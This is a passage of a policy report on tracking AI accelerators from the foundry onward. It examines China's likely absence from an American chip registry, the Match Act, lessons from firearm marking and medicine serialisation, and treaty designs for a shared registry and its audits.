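Nobody has to build a new plant to make unregistered accelerators, because SMIC already has one. SMIC could decline to report to an American registry, so it wouldn't need to falsify its records as a dishonest foundry inside the registry would.

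Weaker chips probably can't be ignored either. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. On paper, they equal about 80,000 H100s. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, and its next system links 8,192. Such a system uses more power than an equivalent one from Nvidia and depends heavily on good software. DeepSeek's failed training run shows that the software was not good enough at the time. DeepSeek intends to use the new site for running models, but it would be unwise to base a treaty on the assumption that nobody will learn to train large models on such hardware.

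The argument therefore still applies to a secret plant, but not to a large state with an established industry that openly stays out of the registry. Huawei announces its accelerators years in advance and probably numbers them for the same reasons as other chipmakers. They are missing from the registry only because it never receives those numbers.

### Why China would stay out

The Chinese internet regulator complained to Nvidia about the H20, an imported chip. A government that objects to an American agency locating Nvidia's chips in China is unlikely to send that agency a list of Huawei's chips.

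SMIC and Huawei also have practical reasons to refuse. A factory record would show SMIC's yields and Huawei's memory shortage, and the US government could use it to work out which restrictions hurt most. The record for the 910C would have to include dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of these parts may have reached Huawei illegally, and whoever supplied or smuggled them could then face prosecution. SMIC and Huawei would get nothing in return from an American registry that left them on the Entity List. Any concessions to China in exchange for joining would have to be negotiated in a treaty.

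Huawei may profit from staying out of the registry. It is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, has said the company will "offer the world a new option". That option could appeal to cloud companies that distrust Nvidia's tracking software.

Such exports would extend the gap to countries that do take part. Malaysia could require importers to register Ascends at the border, which would at least show who held them there. But without a factory count to compare with the customs record, nobody could tell how many Ascends had entered undeclared.

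### What outsiders can find out

Teardowns give the most reliable information about individual chips, but they do not show how many such chips exist. They can identify who made a die, on which process and with what memory, as TechInsights did with the 910B.

Analysts can estimate quantities by counting parts. Epoch AI starts from roughly 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the United States restricted them in December 2024. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each, or 6.08 million stacks in total. If a fifth of the packages failed, production used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

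This mass balance was done from outside, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 accelerators; if it got 90 per cent, the remainder would be enough for 410,000. The estimate of smuggled memory is even less reliable. Epoch AI took the unusual part of two distributors' monthly revenue, assumed that it came from smuggling, and divided it by a guessed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

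Equipment makers publish their sales to China, and analysts can use the machines a foundry owns to estimate how many wafers it could process. But a foundry may make far fewer accelerators than its capacity allows. At the yields above, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about six million Ascend 950s a year, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of actual production. Sales can also be an early sign of future products. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond one die on top of another, which Huawei wants to do with accelerators from 2030. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Epoch AI rightly treats this as a noisy signal, since other Chinese companies buy the same machines.

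Accelerator output is hard to estimate from company figures. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 200-millimetre wafers in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, all of the year's 950s would take up less than 1 per cent of its shipments. Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. That would mean sales of 600,000 accelerators at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, or 1.5 million at $8,000.

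Satellites can show a new plant or data centre, but not what is inside. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centres contain ordinary computers, and that a determined state could build one underground, though at considerable cost. Electricity use and infrared images of waste heat can reveal a large cluster, but Ansari notes that neither can distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such methods raise false alarms. Electricity use also doesn't reveal how many chips a cluster contains. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would use 80 megawatts before cooling if each drew 500 watts, but so would 80,000 chips that each drew 1,000 watts.

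Some of these sources are likely to become unavailable. Purchases of blank wafers are a good check on a foundry's output, but the Chinese government wants 70 per cent of the wafers to come from domestic suppliers this year, and those suppliers have no reason to share their accounts with foreign analysts.

Without China's cooperation, other governments would have to rely on estimates of this kind. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. An exaggerated estimate of Huawei's output could have a similar effect.

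### The Match Act

The US government can try to limit SMIC's production, even though it can't make the company report it. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or Match Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would restrict the machines that Chinese foundries need. According to Eastland, negotiators agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and one other measure.

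Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions in a proposed Act. The Act would ban sales to anyone in China of immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by keeping water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC uses ASML's immersion machines on its 7 nm production lines, and no Chinese company makes an equivalent for mass production. The Act would also name SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for all their plants.

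American toolmakers already face most of these restrictions, so the Act mainly affects their Dutch and Japanese competitors. As introduced, it would have American officials ask allied governments to require licences for such exports and services, and to deny those licences. Allies would have 150 days to comply, after which the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines.

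The Dutch government is trying to get the Act removed from the defence bill. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". The dispute also matters for a registry, because inspectors would need ASML's sales records to check a foundry's capacity, and the Dutch government could help or hinder them.

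Restricting servicing could have the quickest effect on Chinese output. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to adjust machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff, but questions that prediction. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the work for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in lithography machines, although a Beijing company might be able to supply them. Negotiators have since weakened the Act's servicing clause, so companies would need American permission to service the machines but would not be banned from doing so.

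A ban on new machines would probably matter more in the long run, because China can hardly increase its advanced output fivefold without many more immersion machines. The restrictions on CXMT may be equally important. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 assumes that the company will expand HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000. If the Act slows that expansion, the later cases in the coverage table are too high.

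The Act could also make Chinese output harder to estimate. ASML's accounts include every machine it sells to SMIC, and its engineers see at least part of the plant. If SMIC switched to Chinese machines, outsiders would lose both sources of information.

### Whether pressure speeds up self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls argue that they help Chinese companies by removing foreign competition. SMIC's results partly support this. Its plants ran at 68 per cent of capacity in early 2023 and at almost 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when its profit nearly tripled and it was raising prices. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June planned to raise the domestic share of their accelerator budgets from 30 to 46 per cent within a year. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, which leaves more of the market to Huawei.

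But strong demand does not get SMIC EUV machines or Huawei more memory. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit both the number and quality of accelerators it can make. The 950's smaller dies and slower memory support this view. So far, the controls seem to have greatly increased Chinese investment while limiting the computing power it buys.

Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites industry observers who say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing the controls would give SMIC better machines without bringing Chinese demand back to TSMC. The critics' case is stronger for machines that Chinese companies can nearly make already. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools (which remove and add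 thin layers of material) are at or near the standard required for advanced chips. A ban on foreign ones could give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to improve. Chinese lithography machines are much further behind.

The controls can also push chip production out of a registry's reach, a drawback that these arguments omit. Some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC now limits such customers to 28 and 40 nm unless they obtain an American licence. TSMC would have listed any accelerator die it made for one of them, with a lot number and a date. If the designer moves the order to SMIC, China will probably get fewer and worse chips, but no foreign inspector will have a record of them.

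## Marking at manufacture: small arms and medicines

As with chips, governments want records from gun and medicine factories they do not control. International rules require gunmakers to mark every weapon with a number, and US law requires a number on every package of most prescription medicines. To get foreign manufacturers to comply, the gun rules rely mainly on promises between states, while the medicine rules rely on manufacturers' wish to sell in the United States.

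### Marks on small arms

Two United Nations agreements cover the marking of small arms. The *Protocol Against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), or Firearms Protocol, is a treaty that binds only the states that join it. The *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), or International Tracing Instrument, applies to all UN members, but it is a political commitment with no legal force and does not cover ammunition, according to Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006).

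| | Firearms Protocol | International Tracing Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Marks at manufacture | Manufacturer, country or place, and serial number, or symbols with a code | Manufacturer, country and serial number, or symbols with a code |
| Marks at import | Country of import and, where possible, year | The same, "to the extent possible" |
| How long states keep records | At least 10 years | At least 30 years for manufacture and 20 for everything else |
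| Weapons that belong to states | Excludes state-to-state deals, and other state transfers where national security is at stake | Includes the armed forces' own weapons, but with simpler marks if the state prefers |

Under the Protocol, making a gun without marking it counts as illicit manufacturing. States that join must criminalize both this and the removal or alteration of a mark.

The Instrument recommends putting the mark on a part that the weapon cannot work without, such as the frame. For an accelerator this would be the die, since a repair shop can replace the board. But the Instrument also requires marks to be visible without tools, and an inspector needs power and a test port to read an ECID. A customs officer would still need a visible number on the package.

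Some states mark their guns with symbols. Both agreements let them continue, provided that the symbols are simple geometric shapes, come with a code of numbers or letters, and allow other states to recognise the country of manufacture. Small Arms Survey notes that these states, unlike those with alphanumeric systems, do not have to include the manufacturer's name. Foreign police may therefore have to ask the government of the country of manufacture which factory made a gun.

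An accelerator registry could make a similar concession to a foundry that does not want its lot numbers to reveal its output. The foundry could use arbitrary codes, as long as each was unique and identified the government that would answer questions about it. This would be enough to trace a chip found in Shenzhen but not to calculate a mass balance, because nobody outside the foundry's country could tell how many codes it had issued.

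### How a trace runs

Suppose police in Ghana seize a rifle with marks showing that an Italian factory made it and that Senegal imported it in 2015. Ghana can send Senegal a tracing request, which must explain why the weapon is illicit, describe its marks, type and calibre, and say how Ghana will use the information. Senegal must acknowledge the request and provide all the relevant information it has. It may delay or refuse if answering would harm a criminal investigation, break confidentiality laws or endanger national security, but it must explain why.

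Without the import mark, Ghana would have to start with Italy and follow the rifle from there. If a trace depended on five record holders, and each had a 90 per cent chance of finding and sharing the right record, the trace would succeed 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If the import mark reduced the number to three, the success rate would rise to 73 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the Instrument requires companies that go out of business to send their records to the state. An accelerator can easily pass through five companies before it reaches a data centre, and a reseller set up to smuggle chips is unlikely to stay in business long.

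The real success rate is hard to establish. Under the Instrument, states report every two years on how they have carried it out and, "where appropriate", on their experience with tracing. They do not have to count their requests or agree on a definition of success. One police force might be satisfied with the name of the first buyer, while another might need the last lawful owner. An accelerator registry could avoid this problem by requiring each government to publish how many requests it received, how many it answered and how far each trace got.

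An important political advantage of tracing on request is that every state keeps its own records. Taiwan could hold TSMC's list and answer questions about single chips without giving Washington the whole list. This would have been enough to identify the customer that ordered the die in Huawei's 910B. But a request has to begin with a chip that somebody has found, so such a system could never show how many others were missing.

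### Producing states outside the Protocol

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol against the illicit manufacturing of and trafficking in firearms* lists the states that have signed or joined the protocol. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, are not on the list. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan have signed but not ratified. China signed in 2002 and ratified in December 2023, and Germany ratified 19 years after signing.

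A state outside the Protocol may still mark its guns. The United States' national report on the Tracing Instrument (2008) calls marking, both at manufacture and at import, critical to combating illicit trafficking. Importing countries can also require marks on guns from states that have not signed the Protocol. Under the European Parliament's Directive (EU) 2021/555, a gun that enters the European Union for sale must be uniquely marked and registered soon after import, wherever it was made.

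When France joined in 2019, it declared that it would add a proof mark to guns made in or imported into the country. A national proof house applies the mark, so the manufacturer is not the only one vouching for the weapon. The American laboratory that tests H200s on their way to China could similarly add its own certificate to each chip.

An accelerator registry could not simply copy the UN's approach, because even an instrument that applied to all UN members would not bind Taiwan, which is not a member and whose government has jurisdiction over most of TSMC's plants. The registry also could not wait 21 years for China, because at the rate CNAS estimated, computing performance per dollar would double about ten times in that period.

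### The number on each medicine package

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which became law in November 2013, is meant to keep counterfeit, stolen and diverted prescription medicines away from patients. Under the U.S. Code, the identifier on a package consists of a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date. The manufacturer must print the identifier both in readable form and in a two-dimensional barcode. This requirement began for manufacturers in November 2017 and for companies that repackage medicines a year later, according to *Product Identifiers Under Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, published by the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

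The Act does not create a central registry. Whenever a package changes owner, the seller gives the buyer a record of the sale and a statement that the seller is authorised and did not knowingly supply an illegitimate product. Under the U.S. Code, these records must be electronic and include the identifier of every package in the sale. Companies may trade only with authorised partners, and a wholesaler may not accept medicines without the records. If a pharmacy doubts a package, it can ask the manufacturer whether the identifier is genuine, and the manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer.

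This resembles the signed handovers that Cankaya, Zhang and Guin proposed for chips, and it would suit the companies at the NIST workshop that wanted to keep their own systems. It also gives honest buyers a role, which most of the chip proposals neglect. If cloud companies had to refuse any accelerator without a factory record, thieves would find it harder to sell working dies stolen from the scrap, though a buyer who wanted secret chips would ignore the rule.

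A printed number is much easier to copy than the private key in an Nvidia GPU. A counterfeiter could put one genuine barcode on a thousand boxes, and the manufacturer would confirm each time that it had issued the number. Many enquiries about the same package would look suspicious, but only if pharmacies made them.

Wholesalers also handle too many packages to scan each one, so the Act lets FDA define when a company may infer the contents of a sealed case from the number on the outside. This inference is reasonable for a case of tablets from a known manufacturer, but it would be a serious mistake for accelerators, because the prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe boxes with genuine serial numbers and worthless contents.

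### Repeated delays

Congress gave the industry ten years to prepare for electronic records of every package. The requirement took effect on 27 November 2023, but FDA had already given companies another year to get their systems working, according to its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024). FDA then exempted eligible companies for longer, with different dates for each part of the supply chain. Its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period* lists the dates for larger companies, and its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the date for small pharmacies.

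| Company | End of exemption | Delay after November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 | 18 months |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 | 21 months |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 | 2 years |
| Pharmacies whose owners have 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2027 | 4 years |

If FDA does not extend the last exemption again, the system will be complete 14 years after the Act became law. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to small pharmacies, which have less money to build or buy the necessary systems. Congress had foreseen this and ordered a study, due by May 2022, of whether such pharmacies could afford the technology. *A Refill on Relief*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that FDA was only beginning the study in August 2026, when it announced the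 latest extension.

A chip registry should be quicker to set up because it would involve far fewer companies. The foundries and large cloud companies already have the staff and computers for it. The medicine scheme suggests that small resellers, repair shops and neoclouds would join last. They are also the companies most likely to lose track of a chip.

### How foreign plants come in

The FDA has no authority over medicines that a plant in India makes for Indian patients. But according to the FDA's *Importing Prescription Drugs*, any foreign plant that makes or repacks medicines for import into the United States must register with the agency. The medicines usually need FDA approval too. Under the U.S. Code's *Imports and exports*, the FDA gives customs authorities a list of registered plants, and officials can refuse entry to goods that break the rules.

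The duty to number the packages falls mainly on whoever holds that approval. If an American company holds it and an Indian plant makes the capsules under contract, the American company is legally considered the manufacturer. This is like having Nvidia rather than TSMC register accelerators. It leaves the same gap, because the American company cannot number packages it does not know about.

### Whether the medicine scheme works

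The evidence so far is mostly about compliance. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled medicines without identifiers and could not show that it dealt only with authorised partners. ArentFox Schiff reads the letter as a sign that FDA is willing to enforce the parts of the Act it has not suspended. The case also shows that inspectors can object to something as definite as a missing number.

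One warning letter cannot show whether fewer counterfeit or stolen medicines reach patients. Electronic tracing also cannot be fairly tested yet, because the larger companies' exemptions ended only in 2025 and small pharmacies still have theirs. Congress was not certain of the benefits either. The Act told FDA to hold public meetings on topics including whether package-level tracing was feasible, cost-effective and needed to protect public health, but it did not make the tracing rules depend on the answer.

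The scheme is therefore good evidence that a government can get foreign manufacturers to number their goods, but much weaker evidence that the numbers prevent diversion.

### Market access as a lever

A medicine maker that ignores the rules loses its American sales. TSMC and Samsung are in a similar position, since many of their best customers are American. The United States could require every accelerator sold there to come from a foundry that reports its production, and both companies would probably comply even without the foreign direct product rule.

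A foundry that serves only its home market has no such reason to comply. Huawei is unlikely to be able to sell its SMIC-made accelerators in the United States, so the two companies would lose almost nothing if they were excluded from that market.

Other importing countries would have slightly more influence. If Malaysia and Egypt accepted only registered accelerators, Huawei might register those it wanted to sell there. If it exported 100,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, the registry would cover less than 7 per cent of its production, and the rest would stay in China.

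A country can use market access to require marking only on products sold there. An American rule on medicines achieves its purpose if every package in American pharmacies has a number, because medicines that stay in India cannot harm American patients. But a treaty on large training runs would also have to cover chips that never leave the country where they were made.

### Missing marks and missing chips

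The Tracing Instrument treats a gun without the required marks as illicit, so a police officer who finds one can immediately tell that it is illicit, even if nobody can trace it. Police also tend to come across guns because people carry them and use them in crimes.

Accelerators run in locked buildings. Customers who use them over the internet see only the results, and a secret government cluster may have no outside customers. Even an inspector who examined an unregistered accelerator might notice nothing unusual, because it could have a normal ECID that was missing from the registry. A certificate from the registry inside each chip would make the omission easier to detect, since an unregistered accelerator could not produce one, but someone would still have to get into the building to check.

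### Differences in number, value and lifetime

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Huawei will together make about 7.4 million accelerators in 2026. That is few enough for a registry to test each one when its owner installs it, which would be impractical for boxes of pills. The small numbers also make omissions more serious, since 10,000 accelerators are enough for a large cluster, while a few thousand unmarked pistols would hardly affect the world's supply of guns.

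Accelerators are also expensive enough to make careful tracking affordable. A $10 check would add 0.025 per cent to the price of a $40,000 accelerator, compared with 25 per cent for a $40 package of medicine. But smugglers can also spend more on bribes, false leases and replica servers when each chip is worth so much.

Medicines are easier to track over time because patients use them up. Any package from before the Act would soon have expired, and for stock already in the supply chain at the start of 2015, the Act let the record begin with the owner at that time. A chip registry could treat existing accelerators the same way, but they would remain in use for longer. Companies must keep their medicine records for six years, but most accelerators would still be working after that. The Instrument's 30-year period for keeping manufacturing records would be a safer choice for foundries, and storing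 the data would cost very little.

### Ease of hiding and places of manufacture

A loose die is easier to hide than a rifle, but it is useless until several more companies have contributed parts and work, whereas a rifle needs only ammunition. Investigators may also struggle to tell a finished cluster from ordinary servers, while police who open a crate of rifles can easily recognize what is inside.

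Guns and medicines come from factories in many countries, and a small workshop can make a working gun. The UN therefore needs help from almost every government and has to accept some gaps. An accelerator registry needs far fewer participants, but a single refusal leaves a larger gap. If one gunmaker in a hundred stopped marking its weapons, police would be unable to trace a small share of guns, whereas a registry without SMIC would miss nearly every accelerator made in China.

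## Treaty proposals for a shared registry

The United States cannot use export law or access to its market to make SMIC report its production. A registry that covered every foundry would therefore need China's consent, most likely in a treaty. Several researchers have sketched such agreements. All of them would start the record of chips at the foundry, but they differ on who should keep it and what should happen to a state that cheats.

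### Three designs and a later draft

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global compute supply registry as one way to enable governments to halt very large training runs. Makers of high-performance AI chips would register their plants with an international technical body and report how many chips they made, of what type and for whom. A second scheme would give each chip a cryptographic identifier at manufacture and record its later holders. Inspectors would visit plants, sometimes unannounced, and compare the registry with production logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.

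The inspectors could work for the international body or for national regulators, but if China's own regulator inspected SMIC, Washington would have to trust China. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest the body might resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Both are groups of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods, and neither has inspectors. For tracking finished chips, the paper names the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, which fits the task better.

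The same proposal would let governments cap chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled substances. A cap would make the registry harder to run. TSMC has little to gain today from hiding a few thousand accelerators, but under a quota it could sell more wafers by leaving some out of the record.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the export controls that already exist. His Secure Chips Agreement would extend them in four phases:

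- The United States and its allies give every advanced AI chip a unique number and log its transfers in a registry.
- Companies keep a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it, and auditors make random checks from foundries to data centres.
- New chips must have security features, which could include location verification.
- Members stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to any state that does not meet the safety standards of a new International AI Agency.

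Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to arrange, but TSMC is the only foundry among them. If a designer moved an order from TSMC to Samsung, the chips would be missing from the production record. If Nvidia sold chips to a neocloud, nobody would have to report where they went next.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check on each other. They assume that either government might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Data-centre operators would register their chips, and the main companies in the supply chain would register their plants. Inspectors would use cameras and employee interviews to look for unauthorised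 production at the foundries. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, and consider tracking chips from these plants more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | An international technical body | The United States and its allies | A central verifier, using declarations by states and companies |
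| Who inspects foundries | Inspectors from that body or from national regulators | Auditors, whose employer Belfield leaves open | International inspectors |
| What happens to a member that cheats | Governments fine its companies or restrict their trade | It loses access to advanced chips until it complies | Enforcement is outside the design |
| What happens to a state that stays out | Governments may withhold chipmaking machines and design software | It cannot buy advanced chips in quantity | Members may require an international licence for chip exports to it |

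Belfield's penalty would hurt a country that imports its accelerators, because chips go out of date quickly and nobody can stockpile the next generation. The penalty is much weaker against a country that makes them. To punish Taiwan, the other members would have to withhold chipmaking machines, and they would then run short of chips themselves.

A later draft agreement from MIRI (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could avoid registration by dividing a training run among sites that were each too small to need it and connecting them over the ordinary internet. Two sites with 16 H100s each could exceed the training limit within two years, using hardware that costs about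 $1.6 million.

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, obtained these figures from a simulation based on published experiments. In the simulation, larger runs lose efficiency quickly, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would need 4,706 such sites and cost $3.8 billion. Even so, the result is a good argument for registering chips rather than clusters. A record that began at the foundry would list all 32 H100s, however their owner arranged them. The result also makes the small-purchase exemption that CNAS proposed for export control hard to defend in a treaty with such a low limit, because a developer could buy 32 chips in four lots of eight.

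### What the designs borrow from nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Their plants record the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements. According to Ansari, the agency also uses remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. A chip registry would take the place of the material accounts, and mass balance would be used to account for dies as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

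Belfield also borrows the treaty's incentive to accept safeguards. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not accept them, and the Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to accelerators.

In some ways chips suit this system better than uranium does. Each chip can carry its own number, whereas a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid always has some error in measuring it. There are also fewer suppliers to watch. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

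Chips are much harder to detect than nuclear material, however. Ansari points out that border guards can find nuclear material with instruments because it is radioactive, but that AI chips give off no such signal. Environmental samples would not help much either, because making accelerators takes largely the same chemicals as making phone processors, and often the same plant makes both.

The IAEA also plans its inspections around a rough threshold for missing material, which is the amount a state would need for one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, and it is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The equivalent threshold for accelerators depends on the treaty's limit and on how efficiently developers can train a model. It might be 10,000 accelerators under one agreement and 32 under another, and it will probably fall as training methods improve.

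More awkwardly, the NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these safeguards. Two of them are the United States and China, whose chips an AI treaty would most need to count. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. Scher and Thiergart cite the START treaty, which let each side post monitors at the gates of certain missile factories, and suggest something similar for data centres. Monitors could also stand at the gates of a foundry, but would have to search far more carefully, because one person can carry a box of 25 wafers.

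Nuclear safeguards took a long time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its members agreed on the standard terms for inspections under the NPT only in the early 1970s. Like any such body, the agency depends on the consent of the states it inspects.

### What a random audit can establish

Belfield expects random audits to be enough to catch diversion, because a large training run needs so many chips. If one per cent of a registry's records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent, according to CNAS's inspection formula.

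This result hardly depends on the size of the registry, so random audits are cheap. But one per cent of ten million accelerators is 100,000, enough for ten large clusters. Audits under a treaty would have to detect much smaller numbers, which would cost correspondingly more.

| False records among ten million | Share of the registry | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
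| 100,000 | 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 per cent | About 30,000 |
| 32 | 0.00032 per cent | About 900,000 |

An international agency could manage 3,000 checks a year, particularly if it could challenge the keys inside most of the chips remotely, but it could not manage 900,000. Random audits could therefore support a ban on training runs that need 10,000 accelerators, but the limit in MIRI's later draft is too low for them to support.

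The calculation also assumes that inspectors may choose any record to check. If a government keeps inspectors out of its military data centres, it can assign all the false entries to those sites, and checks elsewhere will not find them. The government should have to publish a hash of its list before the inspectors choose.

An undeclared foundry would escape this kind of audit. Suppose a state truthfully declares one foundry and the million accelerators it has made, but secretly runs a second foundry that has made 100,000 more. Inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they check a sample of 300 declared accelerators or all one million. They would get the same result if the second foundry did not exist, so an inspector who thought there was a one in ten chance of a secret foundry before the audit should still think so after a perfect result.

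The IAEA had this problem in Iraq. Its inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared, but the extent of the country's undeclared enrichment programme became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later sought wider access rights to look for activities that states had not declared.

Inspectors could look for chips missing from the registry by choosing a chip in a data centre and looking for its entry, rather than choosing an entry and asking to see the chip. This would expose the secret foundry if any of its accelerators were in buildings that the inspectors could enter, but a careful government would keep them somewhere else.

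Another approach is to monitor the equipment, materials and people a foundry needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an international body track chipmaking machines, photomasks, specialised gases and packaging equipment. Their examples include EUV machines but not the immersion machines that SMIC uses, many of which are already in China. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting whistleblowers and keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could help build an advanced foundry. A secret foundry would struggle without such people, but few governments would want foreigners to monitor their engineers.

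SMIC's location is no secret, but inspectors would have no list of its chips to sample either unless China declared them.

### What a foundry state would gain and lose

Taiwan and South Korea would join such an agreement partly to keep their access to foreign machines and American customers. Belfield adds that states with strict AI rules would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no such rules. If the agreement included China, Taiwan would also learn something about the computing power of the Chinese government, which threatens it.

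A treaty to set up a shared registry would put foreign inspectors in chip plants, which depend on trade secrets. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its trade secrets. TSMC's yields and order volumes are at least as sensitive.

A foundry state would also become more dependent on others. Ansari warns that if chips can be locked to a location or disabled remotely, a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, will control infrastructure that the rest of the world needs. Countries that import chips will resist this. Taiwan might too, if the United States held the key to switch off TSMC-made chips. A registry that only records chips is less open to this objection, so it would be wise to keep it legally separate from any off switch.

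China's position is different because it has little access left to lose. It could gain some, along with assurance that American companies were keeping to an agreed limit. But that assurance has value only if the Americans open their records too. If China alone let inspectors in, it would give away commercial secrets and learn nothing about TSMC. The United States would face the same problem if it alone let inspectors in. Both might prefer a mutual count to no count, yet neither has a reason to go first. They could start with a small exchange, such as opening one Chinese plant and one in Arizona to inspectors, and extend it if both sides kept their word.

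Washington's most attractive offer to Beijing would be the right to buy advanced chipmaking machines, which would let SMIC make many more accelerators. A treaty inspector could accept that increase if SMIC reported every accelerator. But it would conflict with the purpose of the export controls, which is to leave China with fewer accelerators, whether or not anyone counts them. Before the United States could make a serious offer, it would have to decide whether counting China's accelerators matters more than limiting them.

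### A club of allies or a body that includes China

Belfield favours starting with a club led by the United States. The other countries it needs most are Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and all five already cooperate on export controls to varying degrees. He doubts that China would join an international AI agency at the start, because of the general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. A club could begin without waiting for any of this to change, then grow as importing countries joined to keep their supply of chips.

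Belfield also answers the charge that a club would provoke China. He argues that existing controls cut China off, while the Secure Chips Agreement would let it regain access if it showed that it met the safety standards. He concedes that the arrangement might look arrogant, as the NPT does to some states without nuclear weapons, and that the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their purchases.

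The offer to China is weaker than it sounds. China would have to accept standards written by its rivals and let them judge whether it complied. The reward would also become less valuable to China as Huawei's chips improved. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. If that happened here, other countries might join the club while China, whose absence matters most, stayed out.

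The argument for including China from the start is that only China can open SMIC's plants to inspectors. The history of the NPT offers some evidence that rivals can agree on inspections when both fear the alternative, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the treaty together during the Cold War. Their task was easier, however, because the inspections mainly applied to other countries.

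A body that needs China's agreement would also give China a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. China would probably also object to Taiwan joining as an equal member, although most of the chips are made there. Taiwan may be able to take part without joining, since the IAEA already inspects nuclear plants there even though Taiwan is not an IAEA member.

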